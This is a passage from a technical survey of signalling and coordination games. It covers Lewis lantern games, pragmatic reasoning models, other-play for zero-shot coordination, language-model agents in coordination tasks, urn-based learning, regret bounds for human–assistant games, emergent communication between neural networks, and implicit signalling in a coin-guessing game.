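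This reasoning also raises the payoff. If the speaker picks a true word at random and the listener picks at random among the objects it fits, they succeed with probability 2/3. The speaker in the table and a listener who names the likeliest object succeed with probability 7/9. If the speaker always chooses the clearest word, the probability rises to 1.

The calculation has to start from a shared literal meaning. If each lantern fits every route equally well, the literal listener's belief after any message is the same as the prior. The speaker then has no reason to prefer one message, and the pragmatic listener's belief also stays at the prior. Reasoning about a partner can therefore make an existing language more precise, but it cannot choose between two equally good codes for unlabelled lanterns.

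Jacob, Farina and Andreas (2023), in *Regularized Conventions*, point out that such models are sensitive to where the reasoning starts, and that researchers don't understand well when it converges. Their alternative looks for a code that works well and stays close to ordinary usage. Each player maximises

expected payoff − λ · D(π ‖ τ),

where π is the player's rule, τ is the default rule that ordinary usage suggests, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. A large λ keeps the player close to ordinary usage, while a λ near zero allows any code that communicates well. A speaker might, for example, call a purplish colour "blue" when the only alternative is more purple still.

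An algorithm finds such a code by repeatedly adjusting each player's rule to give more weight to choices that have done well against the partner's past rules and to those that are common in ordinary usage. Jacob and colleagues show that a player's average rule stays within roughly 1/λ of the default.

The model can also explain why unusual wording suggests an unusual event. Suppose two expressions could each describe either a common event or a rare one. In the model, the shorter expression comes to mean the common event and the longer one the rare event. For example, "I got the car to start" suggests some difficulty that "I started the car" does not. The rational speech act model needs substantial changes to produce this pattern.

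On four tasks with simple objects, the new model's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with people's judgements, against 0.95 for the rational speech act model and 0.74 for a literal listener. On a separate set of colour descriptions that people had written for a partner, it identified the right colour out of three 83.6 percent of the time, against 83.4 percent for the rational speech act model and 83.3 percent for a literal listener. A model that gives the single best response to a literal speaker did worse on the colours, at 74.3 percent. The new model's gains over the rational speech act model are small, and in the first comparison the researchers used the best-fitting settings for each model.

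*Inference-Based Deterministic Messaging For Multi-Agent Communication* (Bhatt and Buro, 2021) applies similar reasoning to a sender who is still learning a code. In each state, the sender chooses the message that would lead the receiver to assign the highest probability to the true state. The sender sets this probability to 1 for any message it never uses, which encourages it to try that message. A sexton stuck in partial pooling would therefore try the second lantern, even though it gains him nothing at first. In simulations with repeated play, agents whose sender followed this rule reached an optimal code in nearly all runs.

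### Training a player for strangers

Engineers often train cooperative AI systems by *self-play*, in which one program controls every player and improves all their rules together. The players can then settle on arbitrary codes that work well in training but fail with a partner from another training run. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to avoid this failure in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. In zero-shot coordination, separately trained players must work together without practicing together first.

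A game with ten levers illustrates the problem. Two strangers each choose a lever, and both earn 1 if they choose the same one. If the levers are identical, the strangers can only choose at random, and they match with probability 0.1. Now suppose one lever pays only 0.9. Players trained by self-play would still choose one of the nine levers that pay 1, and two players trained separately would then match with probability 1/9, about 0.11. If both instead choose the unusual lever, they earn 0.9 for certain.

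Other-play finds such choices by changing the training objective. Let Φ be the set of symmetries of the game, which are the ways of relabelling it that leave its rules and payoffs unchanged. Other-play maximises

average over φ in Φ of U(π₁, φ(π₂)),

where π₁ and π₂ are the two players' rules and φ(π₂) is the partner's rule after a random relabelling. In the two-state lantern game, swapping one lantern and two lanterns is a symmetry. A signalling system earns 1 if the relabelling leaves the lanterns alone and 0 if it swaps them, so its average is 0.5. Always preparing for water earns 0.6 either way. Other-play therefore tells the captain to ignore the lanterns, which is the right advice for strangers.

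The method's main test was the card game Hanabi. As *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) explains, players see their teammates' cards but not their own, and work together to play cards of five colours in order from 1 to 5. The team starts with eight clue tokens. A player can use one to point out all the cards of one colour or one number in a teammate's hand. Players who train together can give clues a second meaning, so that "red", for example, also means "discard your oldest card". Other-play discourages codes that depend on a particular colour, because the colours are interchangeable. It doesn't do the same for numbers, because their order matters.

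Hu and colleagues found that other-play agents scored higher in Hanabi than self-play agents when paired with separately trained partners. The other-play agents also scored higher with people in preliminary tests. The researchers argued informally that other-play is the best rule designers could all adopt. To examine that claim more rigorously, *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) defines games without shared labels and the problem of choosing a training method to recommend to all the players.

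In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) point out that other-play requires the designer to know the game's symmetries in advance, and that even then several incompatible rules may be optimal. They suggest rewarding randomness during training. They prove that if this reward is large enough, an idealised form of training always reaches the same pair of rules, and that these rules respect every symmetry. After training, each player takes its most probable action.

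In one example, two players each choose one of three actions. Both earn 2 if they both choose the first action or both choose the second, −2 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and 1 if either chooses the third. Players trained together through self-play settle on one of the first two actions and earn 2, but partners from different training runs choose different actions half the time and average 0. With a large enough reward for randomness, training leads both players to choose the third action, which guarantees them 1.

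When Forkel and colleagues paired separately trained players in Hanabi, a standard training method with this change beat all the earlier specialised methods. But too much randomness can remove useful behaviour. In the game Yokai, a reward large enough to make every training run learn the same rules produced very poor play.

Most tests of zero-shot coordination use a form of *cross-play* that pairs copies of one program differing only in their random starting points, whereas independent designers would write different programs. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, checked whether this matters for other-play. They trained 22 versions of the method in Yokai, varying the network design and other technical details, and dropped 11 that played badly even with their own training partners. The remaining versions averaged 4.89 when paired with other runs of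 the same version and 4.85 when paired with different versions, a difference well within the margin of error. The result supports the usual test, though it covers only one game and one training method.

People have not trained by other-play, so human partners pose a different problem. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) provides records of 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player Hanabi games between people, and stand-ins for human players that researchers can use to test their agents. Training with a wider range of partners may also help. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) use state blocking to generate virtual versions of the game in which agents meet many kinds of imperfect partner. They report better coordination with unfamiliar partners, including people.

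### Language models with unfamiliar partners

A language model reads a description of the game in words, so it can look for focal points that other-play ignores. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested whether this helps in a game called Cat & Dog. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a wall, tries to guess which. A correct guess earns both players 10 and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off at no penalty, remove the wall for a penalty of 5, or end the game for a payoff of 1. Bob can decline to guess and earn 0.5.

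Partners with a shared code for the light earn 10. Strangers who each choose a code at random match half the time and average 0, so they should instead remove the wall, which earns 10 − 5 = 5 for certain.

Pairs of different models scored well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its reasoning that nothing favoured either code, but it used "light on" for the cat anyway. GPT-5.2, as Bob, treated "light on" as naturally meaning the dog. Models that wrote their strategies as computer programs had the same problem. Some matched "cat, dog" with "on, off" in that order, while others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, which made "off" mean the cat.

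More capable models did not reliably do better. The small models Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think usually removed the wall, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on no matter which animal it saw. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than GPT-5.2. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was a copy of itself, it removed the wall in about 5 percent of cases, down from about 75 percent. In the remaining cases, it turned the light on for both animals, which gave Bob no information.

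Labels did help in another game, where two codes were worth 10 each and a safe option was worth 8. Separately generated programs nearly always chose the same code by matching the letters A and C with the numbers 1 and 2. A method that ignores labels would have chosen the safe option. But labels can also conflict with payoffs. When one lever had a slightly higher payoff and another had a big red arrow, Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs. Partners could coordinate with either rule if they both followed the same one.

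Language models show similar weaknesses in Hanabi. Hayler and colleagues cite a benchmark in which the strongest models averaged about 15 points out of 25. Experienced people score above 20, and the best methods for zero-shot coordination score above 24. The models also had help from programmed deductions and easier scoring, so the real gap is probably larger.

As a remedy, Hayler and colleagues propose that developers give their models a shared written principle, much as designers might all adopt other-play. Under their first version, a model should avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. With this instruction, models consistently removed the wall in Cat & Dog. The instruction also reduced the failure rate in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2, but it had less effect on models that wrote programs. An automated search later found a shorter principle,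 which favours actions that would still make sense under several interpretations a partner might have. This worked better than the first version when Grok 4.1 Fast played with itself.

The first principle can make players too cautious when they meet repeatedly. In a ten-round version of Cat & Dog, models that followed it kept choosing the safe option, which earns 50 in total. If the players instead risked a guess in the first round, they would average 0 in that round, but seeing the result could settle what Alice's messages mean. If Alice then kept her rule and Bob adjusted his, they could earn 10 in each of the other nine rounds, or 90 in total.

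## Learning a code through repeated play

The plan for ten rounds of Cat & Dog requires Alice and Bob to reason about each other. But a sexton and captain who meet every night may learn a code just by repeating what has worked before, even if neither realises they are playing a game.

### Learning with urns

Suppose land and water are equally likely. The sexton has an urn for each route, and each urn starts with one ball marked "one lantern" and one marked "two lanterns". The captain has an urn for each signal, and each starts with one ball marked "land" and one marked "water". Every night follows the same steps.

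1. The sexton sees the route, draws a ball at random from that route's urn and shows the signal marked on it.
2. The captain draws a ball from the urn for the signal he sees and prepares for the route marked on it.
3. Both men put their balls back. If the captain prepared for the right route, each man also adds another ball of the kind he drew.

Economists call this rule Roth–Erev reinforcement. The probability of each choice is proportional to the rewards it has earned so far, counting the starting ball as one reward. A failure leaves these probabilities unchanged.

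At first the captain is right half the time. Suppose the first success comes on a land night with one lantern. The sexton's land urn now has two balls for one lantern and one ball for two lanterns, and the captain's one-lantern urn has two balls for land and one for water. On the next land night they succeed with probability 2/3 · 2/3 + 1/3 · 1/2 = 0.61. On a water night the probability falls to 0.42, because the captain now tends to read one lantern as land. The table shows what happens after a second success.

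| Successes so far | Chance of success on a land night | Chance of success on a water night | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Land with one lantern | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Land with one lantern, water with two | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Land with one lantern, water with one | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The third row is more likely than the fourth because, after the first success, a water night has a 1/4 chance of ending in success with two lanterns and a 1/6 chance of ending in success with one. Early luck therefore favours one of the two codes, and later successes tend to strengthen it. Once every urn holds 101 balls that fit the code and one that doesn't, the captain is right about 98 percent of the time.

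Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues proved in *Learning to signal* (2009) that this process leads to optimal coordination in the long run when there are two equally likely states. The urns approach one of the two signalling systems with probability 1, even though the game has other equilibria.

### When the urns settle on a worse code

With more states, the urns can settle on partial pooling. Hu and colleagues analyze this learning rule using the fact that both men add balls on the same nights. So if all the urns start with one ball of each kind, a single table of numbers V(i, j), one for each pair of state i and signal j, describes both men's urns. They prove that the expected payoff never falls on average from one round to the next, so it converges, possibly to a value below the maximum.

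They also describe codes that the urns approach with positive probability. These codes divide the states and signals into separate groups, each containing either one state with one or more signals, or one signal with several states. The captain is always right in a group with one state. In a group with several states, his chances of success in those states add up to 1. If all states are equally likely, the payoff is therefore the number of groups divided by the number of states.

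With two states and two signals, the only possible grouping is a signalling system. With three of each, the states can also fall into two groups, which gives the partial pooling code and a payoff of 2/3. With five states in four groups, the players earn 80 percent of the maximum. In the worst case, the sender uses one signal for all but one of the n states and all the other signals for the remaining state, and the payoff is only 2/n.

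Jeffrey Barrett (2006) used simulations to estimate how often these failures occur, which the theorem doesn't establish. Roughly 10 percent of runs failed to reach a nearly perfect code with three states and three signals, compared with about 22 percent with four states and 59 percent with eight. Learning rules that gradually discount old results do better because early luck has less lasting influence.

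Unequal probabilities can keep the players from learning an informative code even with two states. If the troops go by water nine times in ten, about nine in ten of the early successes add a "water" ball to one of the captain's urns. Before the sexton has had enough nights with a land attack to make the signals informative, the captain may come to prepare for water whatever signal he sees.

The same thing can happen in a large population that learns by imitation or evolves. In the *replicator dynamics*, a standard model of such populations, the share x of players who follow a rule changes at the rate

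x · (payoff of that rule − average payoff).

Suppose water has probability 0.6, and the sextons as a group show one lantern on 60 percent of land nights and 50 percent of water nights. The probability of a land night with one lantern is 0.4 · 0.6 = 0.24, and the probability of a water night with one lantern is 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.30. Captains who read one lantern as land are therefore right less often than captains who ignore it and prepare for water, so captains who read the lanterns become rarer. They die out unless the sextons' signals improve quickly enough, and once they are gone, a more informative sexton earns no more than any other. If the routes were equally likely, these probabilities would be 0.30 and 0.25, and reading the lanterns would spread.

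Simon Huttegger (2007) showed that when one state is more likely than the other, a substantial set of starting populations ends up babbling. Christina Pawlowitsch (2008) showed that populations can also get stuck in partial pooling when there are three or more states. In simulations by Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues (2010) with three equally likely states, just under 5 percent of starting populations got stuck this way.

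### Laboratory studies

People can usually learn a simple code without a shared language. Andreas Blume, Douglas DeJong, Yong-Gwan Kim and Geoffrey Sprinkle (1998) repeatedly paired senders and receivers at random and gave them symbols with no prior meaning. When both players wanted the same outcome, the symbols soon acquired meanings. This happened faster when players could see how the whole group had used the symbols in earlier rounds, rather than only their own results.

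Justin Bruner, Cailin O'Connor, Hannah Rubin and Huttegger tested Lewis's game directly in *David Lewis in the lab* (2018). Small groups quickly developed a shared code when there were two equally likely states. They were less likely to reach a clear code when there were more than two states or when one state was more likely than the other. The urn and population models predict difficulty in the same two cases, so they seem to capture something about human learning, although people may learn by quite different methods.

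Reinhard Selten and Massimo Warglien (2007) studied richer codes by having 152 subjects communicate in pairs by computer for at least 60 rounds. The subjects named geometrical figures that differed in up to three features, using strings of letters from a small set, and paid for each letter they used. Coordination often failed when there were too few letters. When the same figures kept appearing, short arbitrary names often did better than systematic ones. When new figures appeared, a code with a separate letter for each feature had a considerable advantage, because partners could understand names they had never seen.

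Selten and Warglien also found that pairs did better when their roles were unequal. Manuel Moreno and Giosuè Baggio (2015) found that when players in signalling games kept the same role throughout, senders mostly kept their first code and receivers did most of the adjusting. Players who swapped roles every round shared the adjusting more evenly. The sender knows both the state and the signal, so it can follow a consistent rule while the receiver works out that rule from its successes and mistakes.

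### Measuring how fast two players learn

These studies don't show how quickly players can learn a good code in a large game. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first learning methods for repeated assistance games that are both efficient and provably near-optimal. An assistance game is a common-payoff game between a human and an assistant who doesn't know what the human wants. Here the human is the sender, the assistant is the receiver, and the state is the human's current preference.

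In the repeated, or online, version, nature fixes a sequence of states θ¹, …, θᵀ before play begins. In each of T rounds, the human sees the state and chooses one of M_H actions. The assistant sees that action but not the state, then chooses one of M_A actions. Both receive the reward r(a_H, a_A; θ), a number between 0 and 1. The human's action may affect the reward directly, though it does not in the lantern game.

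The human knows the state, so after each round they can work out what any other pair of actions would have earned. The assistant learns only the reward for the pair of actions the two players took.

To measure success, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare the players with the best fixed pair of rules in hindsight, that is, the pair that would have earned the most over the actual sequence of states. The *assistance regret* is

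α · (total reward of the best fixed pair) − (total reward of the players),

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how demanding the target is. Suppose the best fixed pair would have earned 900 over 1,000 rounds and the players earned 700. With α = 1, their regret is 200. With α = 0.63, it is about −130, so they have beaten the target.

If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero, or the players do better than the target. The main results set α to 1 − 1/e, about 0.63. The general-purpose method has regret that grows at most like T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors, and a version with some preparation before the game reduces this to T^(1/2). To cut the bound on the average shortfall to a tenth, the first method needs about 10,000 times as many rounds and the second about 100 times as many. No method can guarantee regret that grows more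 slowly than T^(1/2), because that limit applies even to a single learner choosing between two actions of uncertain value.

### Diminishing returns from extra responses

Even a single planner who controlled both players would face a large search. With ten states, five human actions and ten assistant actions, there are 5¹⁰ · 10⁵ pairs of rules, nearly a trillion. The planner can shrink the search by considering only the assistant's rules and pairing each with the human's best response. That leaves 100,000 rules in this example, but the count still grows exponentially with the number of human actions.

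To find a faster method, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues treat the assistant's rule as a set S of action pairs, with one response for each human action. Their *value-of-assistance function* is the best reward available from those pairs in state θ:

V_θ(S) = max r(a_H, a_A; θ), over the pairs (a_H, a_A) in S,

with a value of 0 for the empty set. This extends the earlier problem of choosing a set of actions for a few messages. Because the human's own action can now matter, the planner must choose responses to particular human actions.

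The function has diminishing returns, which mathematicians call *submodularity*. Suppose a new pair is worth 0.8 in some state. Adding it to an empty set raises the value by 0.8. If the set already contains a pair worth 0.6, the gain is 0.2, and if it contains one worth 0.9, there is no gain. Enlarging a set never lowers its value, so a new pair can never add more to the enlarged set than to the original. The sum of the values over many rounds also has diminishing returns.

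Diminishing returns make a good approximation possible. The planner first solves an easier problem, in which it may assign each human action a weighted mix of assistant responses. It then draws a single response for each human action, using the weights as probabilities, which loses some value. For example, suppose ten human actions each give a weight of 1/10 to a response that earns 1 in a certain state, and all other responses earn 0. The weighted solution has a value of 1 in that state, but the probability that all ten independent draws earn 0 is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. As the number of actions grows and the weights shrink in proportion, that probability approaches 1/e, or about 0.37. The planner always keeps at least 1 − 1/e of the value in expectation.

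### A stable human and an adaptive assistant

The real players choose separately. In the method of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the human runs the planner privately and follows the human half of its plan. The assistant doesn't see the plan and learns from the rewards alone. Adding and subtracting the reward that the full plan would have earned splits the regret into two parts:

regret = (target − reward of the plan) + (reward of the plan − reward of the players).

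The first part is the planner's own regret, and the second is the loss from imperfect coordination. Between changes of plan, the human follows a fixed rule, so the assistant faces an ordinary learning problem. The coordination loss is therefore at most the assistant's *tracking regret*, its shortfall against a sequence of rules that changes as often as the plan does. Good performance requires a planner that rarely changes its plan and an assistant that adapts quickly after each change.

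The planner uses an existing optimisation method that often keeps its current answer even after new information arrives. It also uses the same random numbers in every drawing step, because otherwise it could draw a different rule even when the weights hadn't changed. Together, these two choices keep the number of changes to roughly √T.

The assistant runs a separate learner for each human action. Each learner gives more weight to responses that have done well, but keeps some weight on the others so that it can return to them quickly. Its tracking regret over p segments grows like √(Tp). If p is about √T, the regret grows like √(T · √T) = T^(3/4), the general-purpose rate.

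Urn learners would adapt poorly to a change in the code. After 1,000 successes with one reading of a signal, the captain's urn holds about 1,000 balls for that reading and perhaps one for the alternative. If the sexton then changed the code, the captain would see the signal about 1,000 times, on average, before first trying the other reading.

To reach the faster rate, the players agree before the game on a random string of human actions that will mark a change of plan, and on a map from sequences of human actions to assistant rules. When the plan changes, the human plays the string and then the sequence for the assistant's new rule. The assistant decodes the sequence and starts using that rule at once.

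Suppose each player has ten actions and the game lasts a million rounds. The string is 12 actions long, and ten more actions are enough to specify any of the 10¹⁰ assistant rules. Each change of plan therefore takes 22 rounds, during which the human uses actions to send instructions instead of responding to the current state. The players lose at most 22 per change, so with roughly √T changes the total loss is again about √T, apart from logarithmic factors.

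The string might also appear by accident during ordinary play. Because nature fixes the states before the players draw the string, any particular run of 12 ordinary actions matches it with probability 10⁻¹². The chance of an accidental match anywhere in a million rounds is therefore at most one in a million.

If nature could instead choose each state after studying the players' past behaviour, no learning method would work in every game. Suppose there are three states and two signals. Whichever states occur, some fixed code is right in at least two thirds of rounds. But the players choose their rules separately, so in every round there is some state in which they succeed with probability at most 1/2. To do better than that in all three states, they would need a different signal for each. By always choosing a state in which they succeed with probability at most 1/2, nature can keep their average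 score at least 1/6 of a point per round below that of the best fixed code.

### Why 63 percent is the limit for fast methods

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient method can guarantee a fraction larger than the target of 1 − 1/e in every game unless two classes of problems, RP and NP, are the same. RP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a fast randomised program never wrongly answers "yes" and, when the right answer is "yes", gives it with at least some fixed probability. Most computer scientists believe that RP and NP differ.

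The proof again uses maximum coverage, the problem of choosing actions for a few messages when all payoffs are 0 or 1 and the states are equally likely. A response by the assistant covers a state if it earns 1 there. The human's k actions serve only as signals, so the players must choose k responses that together cover as many states as possible.

A 1998 result by Uriel Feige implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish games of this type in which some k responses cover every state from those in which no k responses cover more than a fraction slightly above 1 − 1/e. Suppose a fast learning method were guaranteed to achieve 70 percent of the best reward in the long run. In a game of the first kind, its average reward would eventually exceed 0.68. In a game of the second kind, with the fraction set at 0.666, no pair of rules could earn more than that. A program could therefore run the learning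 method on random states, check the pair of rules from every round, and answer "yes" if any pair earned at least 0.675. It would never wrongly answer "yes", and it would have a fair chance of recognising a game of the first kind.

The guarantee can be weak. In the first lantern game, 63 percent of the best payoff is 0.63, hardly more than the 0.6 that the captain gets by always preparing for water. The methods may do much better than their guarantees, but the paper reports no experiments that test this.

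The number of rounds may matter even more in practice. If each side has ten actions and the unstated constants in the bounds equal 1, the general-purpose bound on regret is smaller than the number of rounds only after more than 100 trillion rounds. The bound for the faster method reaches that point after about 3 billion. The researchers say the dependence on the number of actions may be looser than necessary, and they leave the best possible dependence open.

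They also don't know whether players can reach the T^(1/2) rate without a shared map. The map is a sizeable assumption, since strangers would first have to agree on it. The human also has to run a demanding planning program, while the assistant needs to know only its own actions and rewards. The assistant's half of the method is therefore easier to use with real people, who may change their habits in ways that no planner would recommend. The researchers leave two extensions for later work: long interactions in which the human's preference stays the same, and games in which the assistant also has private information.

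### The same approach with messages alone

In *Algorithms for Emergent Communication*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues apply the same approach to a repeated Lewis game that may have more states than messages. They measure *communication regret* against the full payoff of the best fixed code in hindsight, rather than 63 percent of it.

The players can reach the full target because the planning problem is easy. As in the earlier examples where only the matching action yields a payoff, they can rank the states, here by how often they have occurred, and assign the messages to the highest-ranked ones. The planner also needs to change plans less often. If it changes about T^(1/3) times, the receiver's tracking regret is around √(T · T^(1/3)) = T^(2/3).

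| Game | What the players share before play | How regret grows with T |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis game, same distribution of states in every round | Nothing | T^(1/2) |
| Lewis game, changing distribution, general-purpose learners | Nothing | T^(2/3) |
| Lewis game, changing distribution, specialised learners | Nothing | T^(1/2) |
| Lewis game, changing distribution, specialised learners | Meanings for strings of messages | T^(1/2) |
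| Assistance game, 63 percent target, general-purpose learners | Nothing | T^(3/4) |
| Assistance game, 63 percent target, specialised learners | A string and a map | T^(1/2) |

In the Lewis game, specialised learners with shared meanings don't need a secret string. They can use the receiver's first mistake after a change of plan as the cue, since both players notice it. The sender then spells out the receiver's new rule. With 100 states and ten possible messages, this takes 20 messages.

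Specialised learners can also reach the T^(1/2) rate without any shared meanings. Whether this is possible in assistance games is still an open question. If the receiver has learned the wrong reading of a message, the sender deliberately causes a mistake so that the receiver starts again. Learning takes longer when there are many states. Like other-play, the method doesn't rely on any message having a special label, so it still works if someone shuffles the messages before the game.

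If the receiver's task has arbitrary payoffs, the planning problem again includes maximum coverage, and the guarantee drops to 63 percent of the best reward.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also see signs of the same division of labour in earlier experiments with neural networks. Chaabouni and colleagues (2022) got better results by discouraging abrupt changes in the sender, and Li and Bowling (2019) did so by periodically resetting receivers. Those experiments didn't establish that stability and adaptability caused the improvements.

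### Codes between neural networks

Around 2016, researchers began training neural networks to develop their own codes. In an early study by Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, one network sent another a symbol to identify one of two pictures. Networks can handle pictures and other complicated inputs that would need far too many urns. But discrete messages make networks harder to train, because training normally relies on calculating how a slight change in each of a network's settings would affect the result, and symbols can't change gradually.

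One solution, called REINFORCE, has the sender try out symbols and makes the ones that lead to success more likely, much as the urns do. Another, called Gumbel-Softmax, lets the sender transmit a blend of symbols during training and a single symbol afterwards. *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues, 2020) compared these methods in a number-guessing game. The sender saw an eight-digit binary number, and the receiver saw some of its digits and had to produce the whole number. More than half of the training runs succeeded with Gumbel-Softmax, compared with only about 20 percent with REINFORCE.

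The sender had 1,024 symbols for 256 possible numbers, so it could have reported every digit without penalty. In the successful runs, however, the messages carried little more information than the receiver needed. If the receiver was missing three digits, the messages carried close to three bits. But when the receiver could already see the whole number, the sender's symbols still varied with the number. The receiver ignored them, and shuffling the messages didn't affect its answers. Kharitonov and colleagues analysed only runs in which the players learned the task, so their findings don't describe the codes in failed runs.

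Most of these experiments involve one sender and one receiver. Adding even one more agent makes a signalling game substantially harder, according to *Learning Compositional Negation in Populations of Roth-Erev and Neural Agents* (2020).

Another difficulty is getting networks to build messages from reusable parts. Suppose the sexton must report one of ten landing places and one of ten sizes of force. If the code has a separate signal for each combination, the players must learn 100 signals. With a *compositional* code, which has one part for the place and another for the size, they need to learn only 20, and the captain can understand a combination he has never seen.

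A code can look compositional even though the receiver doesn't understand its parts. In an example from Freeborn (2025), *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, two senders report what a professor is wearing. One signals whether it is a dress or a suit, and the other whether it is red or blue. A receiver that uses standard urn learning keeps a separate urn for each pair of signals. It may respond perfectly to "red" and "dress" together, but if "dress" gets lost, it has no urn for "red" alone and gets no information from that signal.

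Freeborn proposes two kinds of receiver that avoid this problem. One learns only from the separate parts of a message, and the other learns from both the parts and their combinations. He notes that people don't have this problem, since in experiments they readily use the parts of a learned code to interpret new combinations.

In *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations*, Elberg, del Rio and colleagues (2025) train neural networks to play a game in which the sender describes a picture and the receiver tries to reconstruct it. They change the training in three ways. The receiver must attempt a reconstruction after every symbol, which encourages the sender to make each symbol informative. New senders then learn from old ones, but they can use different messages as long as these produce the same final picture. A reward also encourages the new senders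 to use very different messages for different pictures.

The researchers tested the method on two sets of computer-made pictures. One showed coloured shapes, with 480,000 possible combinations of features, and the other showed a robot arm, with about a million. The training pictures included every feature, but some combinations appeared only in the test. The method reconstructed the pictures more accurately than earlier systems that used discrete messages, and it was more likely to give similar pictures similar messages. Requiring the receiver to reconstruct the picture after every symbol didn't itself improve accuracy, but it reduced the number of symbols the receiver needed to produce a good picture.

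## Informing a partner through actions that also affect the payoff

The sexton's lanterns affect the payoff only through what the captain learns, apart from any loss to the two men from sending the message. Many informed players have no separate signal like this. Their partner can learn only by watching their actions, which also directly affect the shared payoff.

In *Coordination using Implicit Communication*, Cuff and Zhao (2011) give the example of bridge. A player who opens the bidding with one club may want to tell their partner that they hold no dominant suit, but the bid also affects the rest of the play. Cuff and Zhao also imagine two printers that work on the same page. The first receives the document and prints in colour. The second prints only black and receives only the first printer's output. The colour printer could save ink by leaving the black areas blank, but it would then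 have to mark somewhere in the image where the black should go.

When its actions also affect the payoff, the sender has to decide how much payoff to give up now so that the receiver can do better later.

### A game of coin tosses

*Online Matching Pennies* (Gossner, Hernandez and Neyman, 2003) studies this choice in a simple repeated game. A fair coin is tossed many times, and the sender knows the whole sequence in advance. Before each toss, the sender and receiver call heads or tails at the same time. Each scores 1 if both are right and 0 otherwise. They then see the result and each other's call. They can agree on a plan before the sender learns the sequence, but after that they can communicate only through their calls.

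If the sender always names the correct side, the receiver learns nothing about later tosses and is right half the time, so the average score is 1/2. This equilibrium is the coin game's version of babbling.

The players do better if the sender uses every odd round to name the next toss. In odd rounds both guesses are then right only by luck, with probability 1/4. In even rounds the receiver repeats the sender's last guess, the sender names the correct side, and they always score. The average is

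½ · ¼ + ½ · 1 = 5/8.

*Online Matching Coins* (Finch, 2014) describes a better plan that divides the game into blocks of three rounds. Throughout each block, the receiver names the side that the sender has signaled will come up more often. In most blocks, one toss differs from the other two. The receiver gets that toss wrong, so the round is lost whatever the sender does, and the sender can use it to name the majority side of the next block. If all three tosses are the same, the sender uses the third round instead. The table shows two blocks.

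| Round | Toss | Receiver | Sender | Score | What the sender's guess conveys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | Heads | Heads | 1 | |
| 2 | Tails | Heads | Tails | 0 | Next block is mostly tails |
| 3 | Heads | Heads | Heads | 1 | |
| 4 | Tails | Tails | Tails | 1 | |
| 5 | Tails | Tails | Tails | 1 | |
| 6 | Tails | Tails | Heads | 0 | Next block is mostly heads |

The receiver sees the tosses afterwards, so it knows which guess was the signal. Three blocks in four are mixed and score 2 out of 3. In the rest, all three tosses match. These blocks always score at least 2, and they score 3 half the time, when the next block has the same majority and the signal is therefore also the correct guess. The average is ¾ · 2/3 + ¼ · 5/6 = 17/24, or about 0.71.

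The achievable score depends on the timing of the moves. If the receiver could see the sender's guess before guessing, they could copy it and score every time. If the sender knew each toss only as it came, no plan could beat 1/2, because past and present tosses carry no information about later ones.

### The highest possible score

No plan can raise the long-run average above about 0.81. The proof uses *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. An event with probability x has an entropy of

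H(x) = −x · log₂(x) − (1 − x) · log₂(1 − x),

and a choice among three equally likely options has an entropy of log₂(3), about 1.585 bits. Write X for a toss, A for the sender's guess and B for the receiver's. The first three steps below follow Cuff and Zhao's proof for a more general game.

1. The tosses in n rounds contain n bits. The sender works out every guess from the tosses, so the tosses and the sender's guesses together also contain n bits.
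2. We can split this total by round. Someone who knows all earlier rounds is therefore uncertain about the next toss and the sender's next guess by 1 bit on average.
3. The receiver chooses B using only the earlier rounds. Someone who knows B alone knows less than someone who knows all those rounds, so their uncertainty about X and A, written H(X, A | B), must average at least 1 bit.
4. Once B is known, there are four possible combinations of X and A, and only one of them scores. If the players score with probability x, learning whether they scored resolves H(x) bits. When they don't score, three combinations remain, with at most log₂(3) bits between them. So H(X, A | B) is at most H(x) + (1 − x) · log₂(3).

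Steps 3 and 4 together require

H(x) + (1 − x) · log₂(3) ≥ 1.

The left side falls as x rises above 1/4, and it equals 1 when x is about 0.8107. For the plan with blocks of three it is 1.33, which is above 1 and leaves room for improvement. A score of 0.9 is impossible because the left side would be 0.63, which is below 1.

At this limit, the three losing combinations are equally likely.

| Outcome | Share of rounds |
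|---|---|
| Both right | 81.1% |
| Receiver right, sender deliberately wrong | 6.3% |
| Receiver wrong, sender right | 6.3% |
| Both wrong | 6.3% |

The receiver is right in 87.4 percent of rounds, which requires 1 − H(0.874), or about 0.453, bits of information per round. The sender supplies 0.126 bits per round through its choice of side in the 12.6 percent of rounds that the receiver gets wrong, when it can name either side without loss. It supplies the remaining 0.327 bits by choosing about 7 percent of the other rounds in which to name the wrong side deliberately.

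### How block codes approach the limit

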